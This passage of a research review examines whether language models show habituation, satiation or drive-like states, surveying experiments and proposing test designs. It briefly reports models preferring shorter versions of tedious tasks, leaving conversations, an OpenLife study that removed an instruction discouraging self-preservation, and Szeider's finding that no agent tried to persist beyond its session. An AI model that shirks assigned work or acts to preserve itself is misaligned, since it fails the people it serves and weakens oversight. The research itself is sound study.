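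An animal gets information about time from cues such as daylight, but its response can recover even when a researcher keeps its surroundings constant, because processes inside its body continue. A transformer has no such process between inputs, which is why a timestamp should be treated differently from an animal's time cues.

When software adds the current date to each message, an experimenter can easily mistake a response to the date for an effect of time passing. The experimenter waits, sends the original stimulus again and sees the response return, apparently without having changed anything else. Supplying a false date would test this. If the response returns when the stated gap is long but the real gap is short, the model is responding to the date, as Siavoshian's model responded to shuffled times.

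### Relaxation exercises after a traumatic story

New text with different emotional content can also change a response within a context. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4's reported anxiety rose after it read traumatic stories and fell after mindfulness-based relaxation exercises, though not to its original level.

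In an anxious person, some of the fall might have come from the passage of time, but here the change was elicited by new text, the exercises. An incomplete return would also be expected if the traumatic story was still in the context and continued to influence the answers. Any added text could dilute the story, so a researcher would need to compare the exercises with neutral text of the same length to find out whether the relaxing content mattered.

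The study measured the model's reports, which are weak evidence of an internal state. According to the University of Zurich, it is not yet known how far the findings apply to other models or how the effect develops in longer conversations.

### Changing the subject

*Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) directly compared several kinds of new text. The experiment used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Each model started from one sentence and had to keep writing for 4,500 tokens. Without intervention, the models soon began repeating phrases such as "Highly recommended".

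Ono Filho inserted short phrases into the text at regular intervals and let the model continue writing. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, then rated how surprising passages of the model's own writing were, from 0 to 10. The table gives average ratings for the main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, over ten opening sentences.

| What Ono Filho inserted every 300 tokens | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.60 |
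| A paragraph break | 1.47 |
| "And so, as before," | 1.08 |
| A new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," | 2.90 |
| A new subject, with the earlier text removed except for the opening sentence | 3.75 |

A paragraph break, which is about as close as a text can come to a pause with no content, had no detectable effect. A new subject raised surprise, but the effect wore off. When the interruptions were 900 tokens apart, surprise was 3.18 shortly after a new subject and 2.00 about 750 tokens later, not far above the level with no interruptions. This suggests that an elicited change may be temporary and that researchers should test more than once after the new text. It is not a test of habituation, because surprise in freely written text is not a response to a repeated stimulus.

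Some of the apparently novel text was copied. Ono Filho rotated the same four phrases, and when a phrase returned, the model often repeated what it had written after it the last time. With interruptions every 150 or 300 tokens, between 65 and 80 per cent of the rated passages were mostly copies of earlier text. The judging model was given only the preceding 600 tokens, so it often could not detect the copying. When Ono Filho counted only fresh passages, a new subject every 300 tokens still raised surprise by 1.25 points, compared with 1.30 for all passages. The increase in how well passages connected distant ideas shrank much more, from 2.37 points to 0.71 with interruptions every 150 tokens.

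Copying could also produce a false recovery in an experiment on repeated stimuli. The model's first, full-length reply stays in the context after its later replies get shorter. If the model copies that first reply after some filler, its response will seem to have recovered.

The setting that Ono Filho calls "habituation" is another possible source of error. This rule in the software that chooses each token divides a token's probability by 1.15 for every time the token appeared in the last 512 positions, so five appearances roughly halve it. The probability recovers once 512 other tokens have gone by. The rule was on for every row of the table. Without the rule or any interruption, surprise averaged only 0.45. An experimenter who leaves a similar penalty on could therefore record both a decline with repetition and a recovery after filler text, even though neither comes from the model itself.

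## Do models become sated with tasks or topics they prefer?

A test of satiation must start with a task or topic that a model picks over others, and the repetition experiments did not have one. Several studies have found such preferences, but researchers have hardly examined how these preferences change after a model has had plenty of what it prefers.

### Choosing the less tedious work

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models from ten providers a choice between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. The model had to complete the version it chose. Three tasks were tedious: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of real acronyms. For most tasks, the choices ranged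 from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160.

Picking the shorter version could simply reflect a preference for writing less. The researchers therefore compared tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of writing. For each model and task they fitted the curve

P(shorter) = σ(a + b log₂ T),

where T is the average number of tokens that the shorter version took, a and b are fitted to the model's choices, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They averaged the curves over the lengths typical of each model and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. If a model picked the shorter version 80 per cent of the time for tedious work and 55 per cent for creative work, the gap would be 0.25.

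Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it wasn't, and this difference grew with capability. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between the difference and a general index of capability was 0.83. Among nine models that answered without reasoning first, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance with so few models (p = 0.10).

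In a second experiment, the researchers first asked the models to write about anything they wanted, and 336 of the 400 essays were contemplative, often about memory, attention or silence. Another model then invented questions that might have prompted such essays. Nearly every model preferred answering these "leisure" questions to answering real ones from Quora, a question-and-answer site. A typical model would pick the most popular kind of question over the least popular about 97 per cent of the time.

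Some apparent preferences reflected only the order of the options. When choosing between samples of professional work, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever option came first by 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and corrected for this bias. An experimenter who always listed the poem first could easily mistake the same bias for a preference for poetry.

None of these results is evidence of satiation, because the model made every choice at the start of a fresh context, before doing any of the work. The choices show what the model expected to prefer. To find out whether the work changes that preference, an experimenter would have to let the model finish it and then offer the choice again in the same context. The same applies to the leisure questions, because each one a model chose was the first in its session.

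Nahum and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after measurement. They asked some copies of a model how motivated they were to do a task, and asked other copies that had just finished it how motivated they had been and how motivated they would be to do a similar one. The before and after ratings correlated at 0.64 to 0.71. This shows that the ranking of tasks was fairly stable, but a correlation cannot detect a general fall in motivation. If the ratings for three tasks fell from 80, 60 and 40 to 60, 40 and 20, the correlation would still be perfect. Completing one task is also very little exposure compared with the half hour that Robke's rats spent with free pellets.

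### Four rooms of letters

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let models choose what to do throughout a session. They built a virtual environment, the "agent think tank", with a hallway and four rooms that each held 20 letters. The letters in one room were about topics the model had earlier said it would like to discuss, such as consciousness. The other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After touring all four rooms, the model could move between them, read and answer a letter, or wait.

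The study tested three Anthropic models from 2025, with ten sessions in each condition. When free to explore, Claude Opus 4 read 42 per cent of its letters in the room with its preferred topics, and Claude Sonnet 4 read 55 per cent there. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read 26 per cent, about an even share. In another condition, Opus 4 still read more letters in its preferred room than in any other, although entering it cost ten times as much as entering the room of criticism.

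It is harder to tell whether interest fell over time, because the published tables give totals for each session and not the order in which the model read the letters. But they do record where each session started, which allows a rough check. Opus 4 began with its preferred topics in nine of the ten free sessions, yet their share averaged 42 per cent, so it must have dropped well below 90 per cent later in the sessions. Sonnet 4 began with its preferred topics every time, and their share averaged 55 per cent.

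The model's interest in its preferred topics may have fallen, but a model that wanted to see every room would produce the same numbers. A better check would use only the time after the model had visited all four rooms, and compare how fast its interest fell in the preferred topics and in the coding problems. Tagliabue and Dung have made the logs of all 90 sessions public, so anyone could run this check. In one session, Sonnet 4 read all 20 letters on its preferred topics, so the number of letters available limited its reading.

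Some models stopped reading altogether, which looks more like satiation. Sonnet 4 often read quickly for about ten minutes, then stayed in one room and wrote diary entries about "a curious state of completion". In more than 95 per cent of test runs, Sonnet 3.7 stopped after 300 to 400 seconds and said it had answered every letter, though in the free sessions it had answered about ten of the 80.

Tagliabue and Dung suspect that their software made the model stop reading. The software showed the number of letters only at the start and kept only the most recent 100 actions in the context, so the number eventually dropped out. When they told Sonnet 3.7 how many of a room's 20 letters it had read, it finished the room before moving on. When they told it that there were 80 letters in total, it treated the number as an instruction to read all 80. Telling a full rat how much food is left would not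 make it start eating again, so the model seems to have stopped because its context no longer showed that there was more to do.

Opus 4 often paused between letters and wrote of "a need to pause and integrate these experiences". The pauses do not seem to reflect satiation with preferred topics, although stopping and later resuming resembles satiation followed by recovery. They often came after harsh criticism as well as after letters on preferred topics.

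### Leaving the conversation

A sated model might also leave a conversation if it could. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave: a tool, a phrase they could write, and an inserted message asking whether they wanted to continue. When three openly available models took over the assistant's side of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, they left 0.28 to 32 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. After correcting for false alarms and for the effect of reading another model's replies, the researchers estimated the true range at 0.06 to 7 per cent.

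The published rates do not show whether leaving became more likely with repetition. The models could leave at every user message, but the rates count conversations that contained at least one departure. Longer conversations offer more chances to leave, so a higher share of them would end that way even if the tendency never changed. With a constant 2 per cent chance per message, a model would leave 18 per cent of conversations with 10 messages and 55 per cent of those with 40. To detect a change, a researcher would need the departure rate at each successive message and would have to compare similar conversations.

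The study's other main dataset, BailBench, can't answer the question either, because it consists of 1,630 single prompts. Ensign and colleagues note that it lacks persistent repeated requests. Their list of situations in which models leave does include users who keep asking for the same thing, often after the model has refused. Even if each repetition made the model more likely to leave, that would not be satiation, because the model had never sought the request.

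The study does describe one kind of repetition, in calls to the tool for leaving the conversation. The tool did not really end the conversation, as its description made clear, but Qwen2.5-7B sometimes called it anyway. When nothing happened, the model called it again, up to about 15 times, before answering the user. This looks more like extinction than satisfaction. Experiments that measure attempts to leave should therefore provide an exit that works.

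### Measuring a model after it has worked

Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment that measured models' attitudes after they had worked. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro summarised a technical document. A manager quickly accepted the summary in half of the sessions, and in the other half rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong. The model then filled in a survey of political attitudes. After the rejections, models were more inclined to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in, by about 2 to 5 per cent of the seven-point scale. Differences in pay and the manager's manners had no large effect.

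The experiment shows that work earlier in a context can change what a model says later. But the survey had no question about whether the model would take on another summary, and nobody had first established that it liked summarising. The models that repeated the work were also the ones whose manager treated them unfairly, so either the repetition or the unfair treatment could have changed their answers.

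*Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) reports that agents' responses became shorter during uninterrupted runs of up to six hours, but this may be because the later stages of a project need shorter responses.

### What would count as satiation?

To claim that a model has become sated with an activity, a researcher needs evidence of four things.

1. **A preference shown first.** The model chooses the activity over an alternative more often than chance, whichever option comes first, before it has done either.
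2. **A fall after the preferred activity.** The model chooses it less often once it has done a lot of it in the same context.
3. **No equal fall after a matched alternative.** Another copy of the model does the same amount of something else, and its preference holds up better. This controls for the length of the context and for the effect of having done any work at all.
4. **A later return.** The preference comes back after a period without the activity.

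Suppose a model chooses to write a poem over checking arithmetic with probability 0.70. After fifty poems the probability is 0.40. After the same number of tokens spent translating sentences, it is 0.65. The total fall is 0.30, but 0.05 of it also occurs after translation, so only 0.25 is specific to poems. In symbols, with P₀ for the starting probability,

specific fall = (P₀ − P_poems) − (P₀ − P_translation) = P_translation − P_poems.

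The starting value cancels out of the formula, but the researcher still has to measure it to tell whether the preference for poems fell in one copy or rose in the other. Suppose the comparison copy had checked arithmetic instead of translating. It might then choose a poem with probability 0.95 because it had done so much arithmetic. If the other copy was still at its starting value of 0.70 after writing fifty poems, the formula would still give 0.25, although that copy's preference for poems had not fallen. The matched alternative should therefore not be one of the two options in the test.

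The fourth condition is the hardest for a transformer to meet, because within a session only new text can restore the preference, and that would be elicited recovery. Habituation could still explain even a result that met all four conditions, as with Robke's rats.

A short search of preprints and the web found no study that meets all four conditions. The table compares the studies above with those conditions.

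| Study | Preference shown first | Measured again after the activity | Matched alternative | Later return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nahum and colleagues | Yes | Yes, after a single task | No | No |
| Tagliabue and Dung | In two of three models | Only as totals for the session | No | No |
| Ensign and colleagues | No | Only as totals for the conversation | No | No |
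| Free Systems | No | Yes, but by political attitudes | Partly, an easier version of the same job | No |

People have not run the experiments needed to fill this gap, so the lack of results is not evidence that models cannot become sated. Testing the second and third conditions requires only a long context and a choice at the end of it.

### Could a model act out satiation from stories?

Even a study that met every condition would face the serious objection that the model may be imitating human accounts of satiation. The text that models learn from contains many accounts of people who tire of a favourite song, refuse a third helping but find room for dessert, or come back to the piano after a week off. A model that has learned to continue such accounts could produce the preference, its decline and its return because the accounts usually follow that pattern. It would need to keep track of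 what had happened in the text, but it would not need to have a desire that the poems had satisfied.

Some existing results fit this objection well. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to rate how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do various tasks. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of other people, and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. People expected humans, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter, and the models reported high motivation to do so. A model that reports enthusiasm for such work is probably drawing on what people write about it.

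Models' aversion to tedium suggests the same conclusion. They were more willing to cut short tasks that people find dull than creative ones, although both take about the same number of tokens at equal output lengths. Wang and colleagues object that developers train models to be helpful assistants, which should not mind dull work. This is evidence against models imitating an ideal assistant, but they could still have absorbed attitudes to tedium from human writing before that training. The researchers had no base models on which to check this.

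Tagliabue and Dung argue that if models were only playing roles, their behaviour should generally be less coherent across situations. They found notable coherence between what models said they liked and what they chose, but accept that role-play could also explain it. Their second experiment suggests how. They gave four models a 42-item questionnaire about wellbeing, with a fresh session for every item. Opus 4's total averaged 178 on a scale from 42 to 294, and rose to 204 when the model had to put its answers in a code block. Within each format, the answers were consistent. Using a code block might change the character a model adopts but should not change a lasting state of wellbeing, so coherent answers are weak evidence against role-play.

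### Can anything tell acting from a state?

One reply to the objection is that researchers could look inside the model, or look for patterns that no human story contains, instead of relying on what models say or choose.

Internal measurements have not yet settled the question. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examines three recent studies of states in language models that seem to work like pleasure, pain or emotion, and concludes that their methods do not adequately separate such states from preferences, value judgements or role-play. In one study, Ren and colleagues placed pairs of conversations in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked it which had made it happier. They then trained simple predictors on the internal activations of 12 models. These predicted the models' preferences with 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.6 per cent for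 a statistical model fitted directly to the choices. Ren and colleagues infer that the preferences are more than an artefact of the output text.

But any answer a model gives comes from its activations, whether or not the model is acting. The predictors could therefore do just as well if the model were working out what a contented assistant would say.

As Williams points out, Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors are not specific to the assistant, so if the activation of a boredom vector rose over fifty poems, it might represent the boredom of anyone in the text. A control could have a character in a story write the same fifty poems. If the activation rose only when the model had written the poems itself, that would be better evidence that the state belonged to the model, though a model playing a character would also have to track which lines were that character's.

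Changing the vectors directly alters behaviour, but the model could still be acting, because a role also guides what an actor does next. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that whether the model is acting may not matter for understanding what it does. That seems right for predicting whether an agent will abandon a long job, but it doesn't help establish whether writing fifty poems satisfied any drive in the model.

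Satiation patterns that differ from those of humans are stronger evidence against imitation. For example, if a model's interest in poems fell with the number of tokens in them, regardless of how many poems there were or how much effort they would take a person, the model could hardly have learned this from accounts of human boredom.

Odd patterns often have mechanical causes. For example, false attention sinks cause a breakdown after hundreds of copies of one word, a pattern that does not follow a familiar story. Opus 4's wellbeing scores rose with all five irrelevant additions that Tagliabue and Dung made to the prompt, including an instruction to dislike cats. That pattern is not recognisably human either, and nobody would take it as proof of a need. Even after an experimenter has ruled out a familiar story, faults, formatting effects and priming could still explain the result.

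It may be more useful to measure how much of the fall the story explains. Suppose a model initially chooses to write a poem with probability 0.70. An experimenter could have one copy write fifty poems and tell another copy, which has written none, that it has written fifty. If both then choose another poem with probability 0.40, the claim alone is enough to produce the fall. If the second copy stays at 0.70, the poems themselves must contribute something, although one sentence may also be a weaker cue for the story than fifty poems.

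## Which animal tests need memory that outlasts the session?

If writing fifty poems did lower a model's interest in writing another, the next step would be to test whether the interest returns. Animal researchers often do this by waiting a day. Waiting changes nothing for a model if the session stays open, and a new session no longer contains the poems. Many animal tests don't depend on a wait and work within one context. Others need a substitute for the wait, and some need memory that persists between sessions.

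| Where the test can run | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Within one context | Weakening with repetition | The context holds every repetition and every response. |
| Within one context | Stimulus specificity | A different stimulus can follow the repeated one at once. |
| Within one context | Dishabituation | The original stimulus can return straight after a different one. |
| Within one context | Effect of frequency on the weakening | The experimenter can vary the number of tokens between repetitions. |
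| Within one context | Choice after exposure | The model can do a lot of an activity and then choose whether to do more. |
| Only in altered form | Deprivation | A stretch of text without the thing has to replace hours without it. |
| Only in altered form | Recovery after a rest | Filler or a timestamp has to replace the silent wait, so any recovery is elicited. |
| Only in altered form | Repetition after the response has levelled off | The main sign is slower recovery, which is itself testable only in altered form. |
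| Only in altered form | Rebound | Software can block an activity for part of a session, but the blocking adds text. |
| Only with persistent memory | Recovery between days | A new session restores the response whether or not anything has recovered. |
| Only with persistent memory | Faster weakening over repeated series | Every fresh session is a first session. |
| Only with persistent memory | Long-term habituation | Earlier days cannot lower today's response. |
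| Only with persistent memory | Graded effect of days of deprivation | Nothing builds up while no session is running. |

Testing whether a response weakens faster over repeated series requires memory that outlasts the session. Lloyd and colleagues predict that an animal working for a reward on five consecutive days will slow down faster within the fifth session than within the first. For a model without memory between sessions, the five sessions are samples from the same distribution, so the fifth will show a steeper decline than the first about half the time by chance.

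An experimenter could instead put all five series into one context, with filler between them. But by the fifth series, the context would already contain four series in which the model's replies got shorter. The model may then shorten its replies faster simply because it continues patterns.

### A fresh session has no baseline for deprivation

Deprivation moves an animal away from a usual level, such as a rat's free-feeding weight or a hen's normal rate of dust-bathing.

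A language model has no such level, because every call to it begins "from scratch" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). At the start of a session, the model has neither written poems nor been deprived of them, so a 0.70 probability of choosing a poem does not correspond to the behavior of a hungry rat or a full one.

A satiation test can still use the first choice in a session as its starting value, because the model writes the fifty poems afterwards and the experimenter is looking for a fall in preference. A deprivation test would need the preference to move away from 0.70 while the model went without poems and return once it had written some, but the preference doesn't change during a silent wait.

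Text can stand in for the hours that pass in an animal test. For example, the experimenter might give the model 20,000 tokens of translation, then offer a choice between a poem and arithmetic. Nothing in the translation singles out poems as missing, so a rise in poem choices might only mean that the model now favours anything creative. Offering another copy of the model a choice between a short story and arithmetic would show whether the rise is specific to poems.

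The experimenter could also let the model ask for a poem, then refuse each request. The requests mention poems, which may make poems more likely through priming, but the refusals may teach the model to stop asking. To measure the effect of refusal in general, the experimenter could just as often deny another copy something it does not prefer.

Merely telling a model "you have been denied this for three days" tests how it responds to a claim, but doesn't deprive it of anything. The response probably draws on human accounts of going without things, and would be the same if the claim were true. The model's effort might well rise as the stated time increases from one day to three days to a week, producing a curve like the one for hens without litter, even though the conditions differ by only a few words. A flat curve would also be inconclusive, since models often fail to act on a stated gap in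 time.

However, a prompt that only claims forty refusals is useful as a control, like the false claim of having written fifty poems. Forty real refusals should raise the model's effort more than the claim does.

### A record of what happened, or a state that it altered?

Persistent memory seems to solve the problem, and many products now have it. Whether it helps depends on what it stores.

Skipping lunch leaves a person with an empty stomach, a state that affects them without any description of the missed meal. A diary entry about the skipped lunch is a record, which may be wrong and affects only someone who reads it.

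Technical definitions often make a different distinction. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, separates changes to a model's parameters from changes to a "persistent state" kept outside the model. That state can consist entirely of written notes, which are records in the sense used here.

**Notes and summaries.** *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes a system that stores individual episodes and facts and turns recurring episodes into reusable skills. It completed 63 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, about three percentage points more than with stored memories alone. This kind of memory improves performance, but the model receives it as a description. A deprivation experiment would also need the notes to preserve amounts, which summaries can lose.

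When a memory store is too large for the model's context, software searches it and inserts what seems relevant. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that irrelevant results and misleading entries become a problem as stores grow. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from August 2026, says that Claude's memory system leads the model to connect a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. For drive tests, missing a relevant note matters more than retrieving an irrelevant one. A note about five days without poems has no effect if the search does not find it, whereas a rat's hunger does not depend on a search. An experimenter should therefore log what the software retrieved before each choice.

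**Memory updated during use.** Titans comes closer to an altered state. It adds a small network, M, whose weights change while the model reads. M learns to produce each token's value from its key, and a larger error ("surprise") causes a larger change. According to *Decision Titan* (2026), Titans also has momentum, which carries part of one update into the next, and a forgetting gate, which shrinks what M has stored. In simplified form,

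update = η × previous update − θ × gradient of the error

new M = (1 − α) × old M + update,

where η sets the momentum, θ the speed of learning and α the rate of forgetting.

If the same sentence arrives forty times, M's error shrinks as it learns the sentence, so later copies change M less. This resembles habituation inside the memory. But the model's replies need not weaken, because a well-stored sentence may simply be easier to repeat. The forgetting gate operates as the model reads, so a night without input still has no effect. (Titans also has "persistent memory" tokens, but the name is misleading in this context. The model learns them in training, and they hold information about the task in general.)

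*MoNe* (2026) updates such weights one segment of text at a time, then stops updating them while it answers questions, so an experimenter can test it repeatedly without changing the stored trace. *Titan-Llama* (2026) adds a similar memory to models that have already been trained, so an experimenter might be able to compare a model with and without one.

The software must save the changed weights when the first session ends for anything to carry over to a second. *Memory for Large Language Models* describes some separately stored parameters that persist from one run to the next. Little is known about how these stored changes fade. *Memoir* (2026), which compares its own design with Titans and several successors, acknowledges that its experiment did not measure forgetting over long periods, which recovery tests depend on.

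**Continued training.** If a company retrained a model every night on the day's conversations, those conversations would change the model itself. Commercial models do not generally work this way. The August essay describes learning during use as "entirely explicit", meaning it happens through text files, and presents nightly weight updates as a vision of the future.

A longer context window would only give a drive test a longer record, though it could make a model a better employee. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the argument that a context window might one day hold six months of work, which is why some people doubt that weight updates are necessary.

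Even nightly training would not necessarily produce anything like hunger. Training on a day of poems would probably make the model more likely to write poems, and the change would not wear off with time. Later training might overwrite it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A response that returned for that reason would be elicited recovery. A drive requires a state that grows again while its object, such as food, is absent.

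### The false-record test

To separate a record from an altered state, an experimenter can make the record false and see which of the two the behaviour follows.

The full design has four conditions. In the first session, one group of copies writes fifty poems and another does an equal amount of translation. Before the second session, the experimenter edits the stored notes so that they list fifty poems for half of each group and none for the other half. Every copy then chooses between writing a poem and doing arithmetic. The table shows the expected probability of choosing a poem, assuming that writing fifty poems reduces it from 0.70 to 0.40.

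| First session | Poems in the notes | If only the record matters | If only an altered state matters | If both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty poems | Fifty | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fifty poems | None | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Translation | Fifty | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Translation | None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first and last rows are the same in every column. An experimenter who never falsifies the notes sees only those two rows and cannot tell the explanations apart.

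For a model with fixed weights and no memory except notes, the "record" column must be correct. The test is still a good check for hidden channels, such as a memory feature that the experimenter forgot to switch off. It is more informative for a system like Titans with saved weights, or for a model that is trained between sessions.

A model that follows its notes may also be in an altered state, because both can affect behaviour. Someone who reads in their diary that they have already taken a pill will not take another, but the pill may also have affected their body. Behaviour is evidence of an altered state if it varies with what actually happened when the notes are the same.

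Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, ran similar experiments. They gave each of thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents a virtual body on a simulated island for thirty hours, with no assigned task. Every hour the software cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but kept the agent's files. These agents later did better on most measured tasks than agents new to the island. For example, they placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for the new agents.

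The model's weights had not changed, so the difference had to come from the files. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing them. One agent had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough creates extra building blocks. After the researchers deleted every mention of the technique, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on three other tasks did not change significantly. Another agent's notes falsely claimed that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted that claim.

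These edits concern skills, but one agent's behaviour suggests how to test something closer to satiation. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, the agent reviewed a list of what it had already made, picked something missing from the list, and drew it on the ground with blocks. Its figures included a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. The agent therefore seemed to lose interest in each figure after drawing it once. An experimenter could add a figure to the list that the agent had never drawn, or remove one that it had. If the agent avoided the added figure and redrew the removed one, the list alone would explain the apparent loss of interest.

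The agents' instruction file is a further complication because it included the line "You get bored easily". Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without that file and with a shorter system prompt. A test of satiation should use agents like those five.

### What does a continuous loop add?

An agent that runs in a loop seems more like a caged animal, since it keeps acting without waiting for a user. Szeider (2025) built such a loop for *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* and ran it three times with each of six models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Szeider told the agent in the system prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could save and search notes and message a human operator, who answered briefly. When it finished a response, the software started it again with that response as a private note to itself.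 Each run lasted ten cycles.

The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent designed a path-finding algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote code for it, and found four bugs by reading through the code, which it could not run. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. For example, a Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophically about its own nature. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects, and all three Opus runs were philosophical.

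That consistency is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Szeider set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, between 0 and 0.2 for all six models. Three runs of one model at such low settings tend to resemble each other anyway.

A loop is useful for drive tests mainly because the model picks its own activities. An experimenter can see what the model does without a list of options, block that activity for several cycles, and look for a rebound. Szeider did not block any activity, so the study provides a starting point for such a test but no result.

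The software gave the agent its full history of messages and thoughts in every cycle of the loop, so ten cycles amount to one long session and don't provide a second day of testing. The stored notes mostly duplicated what the agent could already read, and nothing in the system increased while the agent went without an activity.

The loop's software compared the agent's reflections across cycles and sent it a message when they became too similar. Szeider reports that this rarely happened within ten cycles. In a longer run, an agent might drop a favourite subject because of these messages, and an experimenter could mistake that for satiation.

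Szeider also found that no agent tried to persist beyond the end of its session or complained about existing in cycles. This is weak evidence against a drive to continue, because the agents could do little except save notes and write to the operator.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a more recent study, suggests that the three patterns depend heavily on the setting. It gave ten models, many of them small or fairly old, a folder of files from a public service such as a hospital or a college. In 1,800 runs, the models received open prompts such as "Do what you want". In 80.3 per cent of these runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the turn or time limit. Across all runs, including those with an explicit task, agents spent 27.3 per cent of their turns re-reading files.

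Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's loop, it investigated its own thinking or invented words for its experiences. With the public-service files, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. A preference found in one setting may therefore not exist in another. Inactivity is also hard to interpret, because in about a third of the open-ended runs the agent stated that it needed an instruction, which is unrelated to satiation.

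### Systems with a need built in

Researchers have also built systems that have a need by design. These systems are useful for comparison because the experimenter knows the need exists and can read its value.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define a drive as the distance between an animal's internal state and its ideal state, or setpoint. If hᵢ is the current level of one bodily variable, such as glucose, and hᵢ* is its setpoint, then

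D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where H stands for all the levels together, and m and n control how steeply the drive rises with distance. An outcome that changes the levels by K has the reward

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

In other words, the reward is the amount by which the outcome reduces the drive.

For a single variable with a setpoint of 10, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint. A meal adds 2. At a level of 4, the meal reduces the drive from 36 to 16, for a reward of 20. At a level of 8, it reduces the drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. At the setpoint, it raises the drive from 0 to 4, for a reward of −4. Deprivation, satiation and the value of the meal all follow from the level, and if the level falls between meals, the formula also produces drive recovery.

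Keramati and Gutkin also propose that the brain estimates K from the taste and feel of food in the mouth. This could help explain why dogs that received their calories through a vein kept eating.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave artificial agents needs of this kind. The agents were small neural networks, not language models, and learned by trial and error in simple grid worlds. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also needed to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew by a small amount, g, at every step until the agent relieved it. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, and the agent received the fall in drive as a reward, plus a reward for reaching the goal.

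Needs that refill did not help agents keep exploring. Agents with refilling needs first solved the task after a median of 311,832 steps, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs did not refill, a difference well within chance (p = 0.71). All 20 agents with the need-based reward learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 without it, but this benefit seems to have come from the one-time rewards for picking up the key and opening the door. When Metoyer kept only the need for new views, a simpler novelty bonus worked better.

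Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Across four settings, 2 of 80 agents with this action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

The reset was not worth abandoning the task for. If the drive is D₀ at the start and D_T at the end, the rewards for reducing it add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T,

because everything in between cancels. Three needs at 0.5 give D₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs, however often it pressed reset. Resetting once or twice and also reaching the goal would have earned at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked. The agents settled for less. Their needs stayed low and their actions stayed almost random. With a charge of 0.1 for each reset, all 20 agents learned the task, while a charge of 0.01 rescued only 3.

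These agents had a real need variable, but they could relieve it with so little effort that they showed little sign of seeking anything. An experimenter who saw only their behavior could easily conclude that they had no drive. A lack of directed effort in a language model is therefore weak evidence that it has no drive, unless the experimenter knows that the model has no easier way to get what it seeks.

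Even these needs would not support a test over several days, because they grow with each step rather than with elapsed time and reset to 0.5 at the start of every episode. An experimenter would have to save the values at the end of one episode and load them into the next.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents a need that lasts. Six agents ran for about twelve weeks with internet access, each on a fixed monthly budget. Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that ran out would stop, which the researchers call operational death. Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up every five minutes and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. When budgets fell, agents changed how they tried to earn money. The researchers describe the project as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment, and they kept altering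 the software while it ran. They had also removed a default instruction that discouraged self-preservation.

The budget is an altered state, because each call reduces it. But the model starts every session from stored text, and its only information about the balance is the figure the software puts in its context. An experimenter could separate the effect of the budget from the effect of that figure by showing a well-funded agent a low balance. If the agent began to save money, it would be responding to the figure and not to the budget itself.

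## How can a satiation or recovery experiment be run in one context window?

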